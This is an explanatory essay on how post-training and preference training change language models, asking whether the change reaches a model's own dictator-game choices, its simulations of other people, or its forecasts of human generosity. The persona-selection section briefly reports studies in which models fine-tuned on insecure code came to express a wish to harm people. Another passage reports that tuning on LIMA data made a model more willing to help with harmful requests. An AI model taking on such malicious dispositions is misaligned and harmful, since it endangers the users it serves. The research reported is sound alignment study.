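# Does preference training change a language model's own choices, its simulations of other people, or both?

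## Choosing, acting a part and forecasting: three things preference training could change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing. In post-training, they train the same network further, largely on answers that people approve of, until it reliably writes the part of a helpful assistant. The finished model often shares money or cooperates more readily than human participants do in the same experiments, and it may also predict that people will be kinder than they are.

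How far that change reaches is open to dispute. Post-training might alter little more than the style of the answers. Or it might alter what the assistant does, or the representation of human behaviour that the network uses whenever it writes about anyone. This matters to social scientists because many of them now use chat models in place of human participants. A kind assistant would still serve them well enough if it could portray a selfish person, but not if the network no longer accurately represented how selfish people are.

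### From text predictor to assistant

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows what post-training does by giving the same instruction to two versions of Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. The base version continues the text of the instruction, while the post-trained version answers it.

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step,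 the language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

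Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. But InstructGPT was trained to win approval, and Ouyang and colleagues say this was the approval of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Approval is a poor guide to how people behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) point out in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that raters like cooperative and fair answers, while people playing for money bluff and retaliate.

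Current pipelines are more complicated than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The late part of base training deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a modern "base model" has already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text. The team built many of the preference pairs without a human judge, taking the "preferred" answer from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

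Most published comparisons are between a base model and a fully post-trained one. Shapira and colleagues, who compare 120 such pairs, explain in a footnote that their "aligned" models have typically had both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. A difference between the two models in a pair therefore reflects post-training as a whole. Attributing it to preference training requires a checkpoint from partway through post-training, which few studies use.

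Studies that separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training attribute much of the change to supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 value-laden questions to models at many points during post-training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on logged conversations with an older chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Preference training on a standard dataset then moved stances less. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values. When they deliberately built pairs that differed in values, preference training did reshape the model's stances. So the small effect comes from the usual data and is weak evidence about what preference training can do.

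*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model lineages from base through fine-tuning to preference or reward training, and had copies of each model play 200-round social dilemmas against one another. Letting the players see forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the last stage, so most of the growth in this effect came before any preference training. With the longer history, the tuned models also cooperated less on average than their base models in all six games that offered a simple choice between cooperating and not. These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the result is a reason not to assume that post-training always makes models kinder.

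### One game, three questions

The dictator game is the simplest experiment for seeing what preference training could change. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say ten dollars, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In most other economic games, a generous move may be self-interested, because players act on what they think their partner will do. In the dictator game the partner does nothing, so the amount given reflects the dictator's own preferences.

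The human benchmark comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of 616 experiments. People gave an average of 28.3% of the money, as quoted in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024). The average was 30.6% in the 94 standard experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected themselves. In the 41 studies for which they had full data, choices clustered at a few amounts, with about 35% of people giving nothing, 26% giving exactly half and 8.5% giving everything.

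The benchmark also depends on the game's rules and wording. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust, except that giving drops markedly when the dictator may also take money from the stranger. In a set of all-or-nothing games that differed only in the verb describing the choice, the share of altruistic choices ranged from 5% with "boost" to 29% with "steal". A fair comparison therefore requires giving the model and people the same instructions.

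With the instructions fixed, an experimenter can still ask a chat model three different things.

The question "How much do you give?" elicits the model's own choice, the decision it makes when it is assigned no other role. The human average is not the correct answer to this question, so an assistant that gives away half the money is no more mistaken than a generous person who does the same.

A model given the prompt "You are this person; how much do you give?" has to choose in character. The description of the person, called the persona prompt, can be a list of traits or a short biography. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses traits. It reports simple dictator games played by AI agents with set degrees of self-interest, inequity aversion and concern for efficiency, alongside agents distinguished only by interests such as taxidermy and swimming. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training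 makes large language models less human-like*, use a biography in the form of a mock interview, in which the participant states an age, a nationality, an education and so on. In-character choices can be judged for accuracy, though rarely from a single answer, since many real people do give half. The test is whether the choices of many personas together match the spread of human choices, including the large group of people who keep everything.

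A model that answers "How much do people give?" is making a third-person forecast. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one by giving it the original instructions and asking it to imagine "a population of 1,000 people living in" a named country. Here the human data are the right answer, so a forecast that people give more than they actually did is an error.

The three answers can differ. Someone who always gives half may know that most people give less, and may be able to play a miser on stage. Chat models can show the same separation. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where two players in turn choose to cooperate or to exploit each other, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated at a rate of about 0.95 in its own moves but estimated other players' rates at between 0.50 and 0.63. GPT-4o's choices were also sensitive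 to wording. After the prompt was reworded, its rate for one of the game's three decisions fell from 0.95 to 0.02, while its matching belief about others fell only from 0.57 to 0.33. Researchers who ask a single question in a single wording can easily mistake one of these quantities for another.

### Who "you" is in a base model's prompt

The first of the three questions, about the model's own choices, has no proper counterpart for a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write any character. In one of its examples, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which a man named David wants a job for himself and so gives his former colleague Linda a lukewarm reference for it. David is selfish, but it would be odd to conclude that the base model is too, because a different opening would have produced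 a different David.

The word "you" in a base model's prompt also refers to whoever the surrounding text implies. In the transcripts of psychology experiments that Binz and colleagues collected, many sentences begin "You press", and "you" is a particular volunteer at a keyboard. If a base model's prompt contains the instructions of a dictator game, the most likely continuation might be a student's decision, the next paragraph of the instructions, or a textbook's commentary on the experiment. If the same instructions follow a run of dialogues with a helpful AI, the most likely speaker becomes a helpful AI. Marks and colleagues note that researchers once made rudimentary assistants this way, with fourteen sample conversations and no post-training.

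Post-training gives the model a default speaker. Developers train the network on dialogues in which the assistant always has the next turn, so "you" afterwards refers to the assistant persona unless the prompt overrides it. The model's own choices are the choices this persona makes, and in this sense post-training creates them more than it alters them.

This complicates any direct comparison. If a base model "gives" 28% and its chat version gives 50%, the first number is something like a guess about an unnamed participant, while the second is the policy of one character. Bhatia and colleagues control the format by adding the word "Response:" after each question to a base model, and Liu and colleagues do so by asking every checkpoint for a rationale and then an action, but neither method settles who is acting. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, where players pay to benefit others, the base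 models cooperated about 53 or 54% of the time on average whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or barely more than the cost. That looks more like a near coin-toss between two labels than like goodwill, though an average over seven lineages could hide firmer habits in some of them.

### Reading the answer

There are two ways to get a number out of a model. The obvious one is to let it write an answer and then interpret the text. This works for any chat model and lets the model reason before it decides, but the text may need converting into numbers. For one experiment, GPT-4 predicted that about 300 people in 1,000 would leave something but less than half, and Capraro and colleagues spread those 300 evenly over gifts of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. A single written answer is also only one sample of what the model might have written, so experimenters often repeat the prompt many times and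 count the answers.

The other way is to read the probabilities directly. Before a model emits any token, it assigns a probability to every token it could emit next. Shapira and colleagues end each prompt with an unfinished record that needs only a decision to complete it, and look at the probabilities of the decision tokens, such as "accept" and "reject". They then rescale:

predicted rate of acceptance = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

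If "accept" has probability 0.60 and "reject" 0.30, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the predicted acceptance rate is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. The method needs no sampling and works the same way for base and tuned models. It is unreliable when a model puts little probability on the decision tokens, so Shapira and colleagues drop pairs in which either model gives them less than 80% on average. It also excludes any reasoning that a model would normally write first. Binz and colleagues use a similar method, measuring the probability a model assigns to each response a participant made, across nearly 26 million responses.

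The problem is that the meaning of such a probability depends on what the model is doing. Suppose the token for "keep everything" has probability 0.35. If a base model is completing the record of an experiment, the natural reading is that about a third of participants keep everything, which is close to the truth. If a chat model is deciding for itself, 0.35 is the chance that it keeps the money on a given run, and there is no reason for that to match the proportion of selfish people in a population. A chat model that always gives half would score badly as a predictor of human choices even if it had no false beliefs about humans. Shapira and colleagues recognise the difference between playing and predicting, and in some prompts they ask the model directly what a human would do.

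### What might have changed

There are three possible answers. The first is that post-training mostly changes style, meaning format and tone, and leaves knowledge and abilities as they were after pretraining. The second is that it changes the assistant's choices but not how well the network can portray and predict ungenerous people. The third is that it changes both, so that training the assistant to be kind also makes it portray people as kinder than they are and predict that they will act more kindly than they do.

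Telling these apart requires distinguishing a model's statements about people from the information about them stored in the network, sometimes called its world model. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The same line could come from an author who knows better and wants the character to be wrong, or from one who believes it too.

Forecasts have the same ambiguity. When GPT-4 predicted more giving than people showed, Capraro and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its training data, or that RLHF had given it an over-optimistic view of human altruism. But the assistant may have learned to describe people favorably while the network still encodes accurate figures. One way to check is to request the same information outside the assistant role, for instance by having the network fill in a results table from a laboratory report.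 If the numbers are realistic, the network kept the knowledge and only the assistant's answers changed. If they are not, the knowledge may be gone, or the table may have been a bad prompt. If the base model fills in the same inflated numbers, post-training did not cause them.

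## The view that tuning mostly changes style

The claim that post-training changes little besides style is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, their word for post-training, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write a patient expert's reply, and tuning selects that kind of reply while adding almost no expertise.

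If this view is right, a chat model should still have accurate information about how selfish people are, because it learned this before tuning. The implication for the assistant's own generosity is less clear, because giving away half of ten dollars is neither knowledge nor a format, and not obviously a capability.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if tuning mainly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They collected 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction prompts, and added 250 more, most of which they wrote themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on these 1,000 examples, with no preference training.

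Crowd workers compared the result, also called LIMA, with other chat models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. This is good evidence that a base model needs little tuning data to become a passable assistant.

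People's votes on answers are weaker evidence about capabilities, since people vote partly on style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers to those same problems 84% of the time. As they added more mathematics examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

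### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. They gave a question to the tuned model and let it write a whole answer, always taking its most probable token. Then they went back over the answer. At each position they gave the base model the question plus the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranked all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities. The rank of the token that the tuned model had actually chosen determined how they classified the position:

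- **unshifted**, if the token also came first under the base model;
- **marginal**, if it came second or third;
- **shifted**, if it came lower than third.

Across 1,000 questions put to Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, although elsewhere the paper gives the shifted share as 5 to 7% in three pairs of models. In one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. The tokens that shifted most often included "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "apologize". Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers came from the base model and that tuning mostly supplied the style.

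The two models also differed less as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tokens the tuned model chose ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and near the end the base model gave them probabilities close to 1.

Some of this decline comes from the method. The base model always receives the tuned model's earlier words, and pretraining teaches a network to continue a text consistently. If an answer opens with "I'd split it evenly, so I'd give", a competent base model will rank "$5" as the most likely next word. The position then counts as unshifted, even if the base model would have kept the money had it written the whole answer. The method can therefore detect a changed decision only at the words that first reveal it, and the two models will appear to agree on everything after that.

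The decline also does not hold for every kind of tuned model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The tokens that set it apart from ordinary models were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps". But the rate of disagreement fell to about 20%, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The ordinary models in this test had only 1.5 billion parameters, so size could explain part of the difference. Size is probably not the main reason, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters differed little from the larger one.

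### Prompting in place of tuning

If tuning teaches only style, a good prompt should be able to replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, for base models. Its roughly 1,000 tokens describe the role of a helpful and harmless assistant and give three sample questions with answers in a typical chat style, including numbered lists and a friendly summary. They had OpenAI models score the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With the prompt, the average for Llama 2 70B rose from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of its official chat version. Mistral 7B with the prompt also beat its tuned version, while Llama 2 7B fell a little short.

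Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found less support for this idea in a wider test, reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They tried the URIAL prompt on nine base models, using a standard benchmark of two-turn conversations, and the tuned version of each model had a higher average score. The gap was only 0.1 points for Llama 2 70B, but 2.3 for Llama 3 70B and 2.5 for GPT-4, whose base model OpenAI made available to them. Most of the GPT-4 gap came from the second turn. URIAL's examples have only one turn, and adding two-turn examples recovered some of the loss in the smaller models Zhao and colleagues tried.

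They also found that Lin and colleagues' sampling settings accounted for part of the performance. When they always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, the base Mistral 7B with no examples scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with the prompt. This supports the hypothesis in one way, because the base model could follow instructions without any demonstration. But the gap was generally wider for the more capable models.

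### Measuring the superficial part

These experiments show that cheap methods get most of the way to a chat model, without saying how much of the change is superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure it. Inside a language model, many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. A final matrix, *W*, then turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of the base model and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

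scores = (W + ΔW) h

Chen and colleagues trained the correction, ΔW, to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to the tuned model's. The correction can make "To find" more likely than a heading mark as an opening, but it cannot change how the layers combine information from earlier in the text. The researchers count whatever it recovers as superficial knowledge.

For two sizes of Llama 2, the correction recovered all of the chat version's improvement on tests of harmful and toxic output, 78% of its improvement in truthfulness and 58% of its improvement in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 3.7% of the mathematics problems, the corrected one 14.0% and the chat version 23.0%. The base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, where the correction removed nearly all of the difference, but more of it remained later in the answer.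 Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context.

The result depends on what one is prepared to call superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to limit the word to what a change in the final matrix can achieve. They measure instead how much information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task:

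C(task, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, scores at least δ on the task

The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the shortest known program gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, though no base model tested had reached 30% unaided. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score as a base model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, in the sense that post-training makes abilities from pretraining easy to reach. They add that the post-training data included training material for this test, which may explain some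 of the effect.

Neither measurement covers generosity. The closest thing to a choice that either covers is refusal. On Chen and colleagues' set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.66 on a measure where lower is safer. The chat version scored zero, and so did the base model with only its final matrix changed. A change that is shallow in the network can therefore completely reverse a model's conduct. So can a change that is small when measured in bits, because the instruction "Give half the money" is a very short program. By that standard, almost any change of policy would count as superficial, including one from always keeping the money to always sharing it.

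### One decision in 120 tokens

Suppose a chat model answers the dictator game in 120 tokens, restating the rules, mentioning fairness and giving away $5 of the $10. Suppose too that the base model, completing the same answer, would most likely have given nothing. The amount is the decision token, and it makes up 0.8% of the answer. Lin and colleagues found that just under 8% of tokens shifted on average, which would be about nine in an answer of this length. Tuning could therefore reverse the choice even if the other eight shifted tokens were only greetings and connecting words.

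The count might even miss the reversal. Human players keep everything more often than they split the money evenly, so a base model that reproduced their choices would rank "0" first and "5" second. The chat model's "5" would then be a marginal token, among the 92% of positions where the models roughly agree, although the most likely gift had gone from nothing to half. Lists of frequently shifted tokens can also leave out changed decisions. The decision token varies with the question, and may be a number in one answer and "accept" or "reject" in another, as in the games Shapira and colleagues use. "However" and "Thank" appear in answers on every subject, so such a list will consist mostly of style words whatever else has changed.

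*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives direct evidence that a few tokens can account for most of a training effect. It compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Depending on the training method, 83% to 98% of positions had nearly the same next-token probabilities before and after training. The team then had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' probabilities differed sharply. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%. At the positions where the models differed sharply, more than 80% of the trained model's top choices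 were among the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues' method would not have classed any of those choices as shifted.

This was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and preference training may spread its changes differently. *Sparse but Critical* itself reports that supervised fine-tuning alters far more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' categories to models trained for reasoning, describes many of the shifts from fine-tuning as changes in what to say as well as how to present it. Still, the swapping experiment shows that a small share of changed tokens does not imply a small change in results. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, their corrected base model was asked for the price of a bakery order. It laid out its working as a chat model would, but reached a total of $894. The chat version gave the correct total,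 $694, which differs by one digit.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. People did not show this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the study's last experiment compared models including a pretrained Llama 3.1 and a version tuned for chat, and the researchers concluded that the bias probably came from tuning. The bias affects who gets helped in a dilemma, even though leaning towards a particular word regardless of the question looks like a habit of style.

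Safety language raises the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues put disclaimers and refusals among the stylistic tokens. For a reminder to see a doctor at the end of an answer, that seems fair. But "cannot" near the start of an answer often means that the model has declined a request it would otherwise have carried out, and that is a decision. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the two are separable. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's examples, which are meant to teach an assistant's style and include only 13 sensitive requests, the harmfulness score rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The model had learned from a thousand model answers and had become more willing to help with harmful requests. (The original LIMA did better on a small test, with safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.)

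Opinions can also change independently of knowledge. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 on two datasets. Training on logged chatbot conversations made the model much more neutral on immigration, while training on synthetic instructions left its neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall in either case, which fits the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis about knowledge. But the two datasets gave the model different positions on a political question, which is hard to describe as a difference of format.

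### What the base model already contained

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that if a few examples in a prompt can produce the same refusals and opinions, the base model must already have been able to produce them, and tuning only made them its usual output. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue explicitly that when a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it.

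They tested this by trying to make base models reproduce the answers of their chat versions. For each question, they drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one that shared the most words with a chat answer. With the best prompts, this overlap averaged 0.33 on a set of open-ended questions, almost the same as the 0.34 between two Llama 2 chat answers. On a set of controversial yes-or-no questions, it averaged 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two chat answers. However, the best prompts included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to match. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can write such an answer when told roughly what it should contain, but not that it would arrive at the content unaided.

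Tuning also changed the model's stance on the controversial questions. The Llama 2 base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides and was much more consistent in doing so. Lake and colleagues see this as a gain, because one chat answer covers the useful points that were spread over several base model answers. But it makes the chat model worse for simulating a population, because most people take a side when asked such questions.

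The reply is convincing as an argument about capacity. Preference training need not have invented generosity, since the pretraining text is full of generous people. But it is full of selfish people too, and three examples of selfish conduct would presumably draw selfish answers from a base model just as easily. Which behavior the base model shows depends on the prompt. One of URIAL's three examples declines to help someone torture a friend, and with the full prompt Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5. A chat model needs no such example because post-training has already set its default behavior, which is what an experimenter measures by asking for the model's own choice.

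The reply is harder to assess with today's base models because developers now include assistant-like text in base training. If one of these models behaves like an assistant after three examples, that text may be part of the reason.

Experiments with URIAL and its successors don't test whether tuning removes a model's ability to simulate other people. They start from a base model and try to reach the behaviour of a chat model, so success shows only that tuning added little. Finding out what tuning removed requires the opposite experiment, which starts from a chat model and tries to recover what the base model could do. Lin and colleagues found a case of apparent loss, in which Mistral's tuned 7B model denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the base model with their prompt correctly answered that it was now Meta. One wrong answer about a company proves little about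 whether tuning removes knowledge of human selfishness. To test that, researchers could tell a chat model to play a selfish person and see whether it keeps the money as often as selfish people do.

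## Two views of what happens to simulations of other people

If post-training does change what the assistant chooses, there are two views of what happens to the other characters the network can simulate. According to the persona selection model, post-training reshapes one character, the assistant, and leaves the others roughly as pretraining made them. The other view has no settled name, but it can be called the shared-weights view because it starts from the fact that all the characters depend on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If it is right, rewarding the assistant for sharing also makes the misers and strangers that the network simulates more generous.

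### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026. They argue that predicting text well requires predicting people. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum, a network needs some representation of what the speaker wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training refines its representation of one of them. They credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards. One forerunner, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), discusses a version called the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis".

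*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes post-training as building the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the assistant need not be a ready-made character from the training text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tries to locate the assistant as one region in a larger space of characters inside the network.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect this. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the assistant behaves as some helpful, knowledgeable person might, so a network that can already simulate people can easily fit the data by simulating such a person. Training also seems more likely to adapt a network's existing abilities than to build new ones from scratch. These reasons support the claim that the assistant is a character more strongly than the claim that the other characters stay the same, because adapting a network's ability to simulate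 people could change all its simulations.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about the speaker

The case for the other characters staying the same is clearest in the strict version of the theory, which treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. A base model's prompt leaves open who is speaking, and a training example works like evidence about the speaker's identity:

P(speaker | answer) ∝ P(speaker) × P(answer | speaker)

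The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the assistant splits ten dollars evenly in the example, kinds of speaker who would probably do that become more likely, and misers become less likely. The last term, which describes how each kind of speaker behaves, does not change, so on this account the network learns that the assistant is not a miser without learning anything new about how misers behave.

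Some experimental results fit this account well. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the users' prompts asked for insecure code. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program may well be malicious, while someone who writes one on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

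The theory might not have predicted these results in advance. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the first group of models had stayed well behaved, a supporter could have explained that too. The bird names are stronger evidence for it, since few people alive today use them. But these results only show what the assistant becomes after training, not whether the model can still play an honest programmer or a modern birdwatcher as well as before.

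Marks and colleagues themselves say the strict version "seems somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". Tuned networks contain a few features that their base models lack, and in one coin-flip test, the assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote in the user's voice. They also describe a looser version, in which the network still simulates characters but post-training adds "lightweight" changes, such as a filter that removes sexual content whichever character is speaking. A similar filter against selfish conduct would make every character look kinder, even if the network still had accurate information about how selfish people are.

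### One set of weights for every character

The shared-weights view starts from the fact that a network has no separate weights for each character. When a training step makes the assistant more likely to share, it adjusts weights that the network also uses to write misers, and nothing in the reward preserves how the network writes them. Shapira and colleagues argue that this could affect prediction, because a model trained on approval learns to predict the behaviour that people endorse instead of the behaviour they exhibit.

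*R²A* (2026), which builds on the persona selection model, has a formula that makes the disagreement precise. It splits a model's output into the selection of a persona and the way that persona then acts. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over characters of P(character | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, character)

Under strict persona selection, training changes only the first factor, the probability that a given character is speaking. Under the shared-weights view, training should also change the second factor, so that the same character acts differently afterward. *R²A* presents the split as a description of behaviour and does not require the network to have separate parts for the two factors.

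Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made an early argument, in *Predicting vs. Acting*, that training a model to act damages its ability to predict. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned with RLHF. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The tuned versions did worse on a range of texts that included Wikipedia, new BBC stories and even conversations with chat assistants. They still did worse after all the models were trained further on the same kinds of text. The researchers suspect that the trade-off is fundamental, because a model that writes long, coherent answers benefits from making its own next words predictable, while a model of other people's text has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next.

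One of their findings fits persona selection better. When the tuned models continued their own text, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. But on text that people had written, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models, so the narrowing appeared only when they wrote in their own voice. They had become worse at predicting other people's text, but not because they treated everyone as an assistant who always says the same thing. The models are also fairly old, and perplexity on BBC stories is weak evidence about generosity.

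### How preference training tilts the odds

The mathematics of preference training shows how far it should move a model's answers on a given prompt. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(tuned, base)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible solution is

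tuned(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

- **x** is a complete answer.
- **base(x)** is its probability under the starting model. In practice this is often a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and not a base model in the strict sense.
- **r(x)** is the reward for the answer.
- **β** sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the reward move the model further.
- **Z** is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

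*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the formula by holding the prompt fixed and finding the point where shifting a little probability from one answer to another would no longer improve the total. At that point, log tuned(x) equals log base(x) plus r(x)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the formula. The paper calls the result an exponential tilt because it reweights the starting distribution towards answers with high rewards.

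An invented dictator game illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the starting model gives nothing with probability 0.5, half the money with probability 0.4 and everything with probability 0.1, so its average gift is 30% of the money. Raters dislike the selfish answer and like the other two equally, so the selfish answer earns a reward of 0 and the others earn 1 each. Let β be 1.

| Gift | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability |
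|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.40 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Everything | 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.86, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. The average gift rises from 30% to 44%. With β at 0.5, it would rise to about 53%.

If the tilt applies only to the assistant, the model's forecast of other people's gifts stays at 30%. If it spreads fully to the network's representation of people in general, that forecast also rises to 44%. The assistant's own gift is 44% in both cases, so measuring it cannot distinguish between them.

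### Preference collapse

Tilting can also reduce the variety of answers. Without the KL penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy would be to give the answer with the highest reward every time. The penalty prevents this in theory, but it has a side effect that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe by comparing two answers, A and B:

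tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Raters in the invented game were equally happy with a gift of half and a gift of everything, so the reward doesn't change the odds between them, which stay at 4 to 1 after training. Had the starting model favoured half by 99 to 1, the tuned model would have done so too, even though the raters liked both gifts equally. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. This can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. When they drew pairs of answers from a Llama 2 model before RLHF, it usually favoured one of the two almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

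Real networks may concentrate on fewer answers than the formula implies. As β approaches zero in the invented game, the ideal solution drops the selfish answer and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network that cannot represent such an ideal exactly tends to drift towards a single approved answer. In this game, that would probably mean giving half every time.

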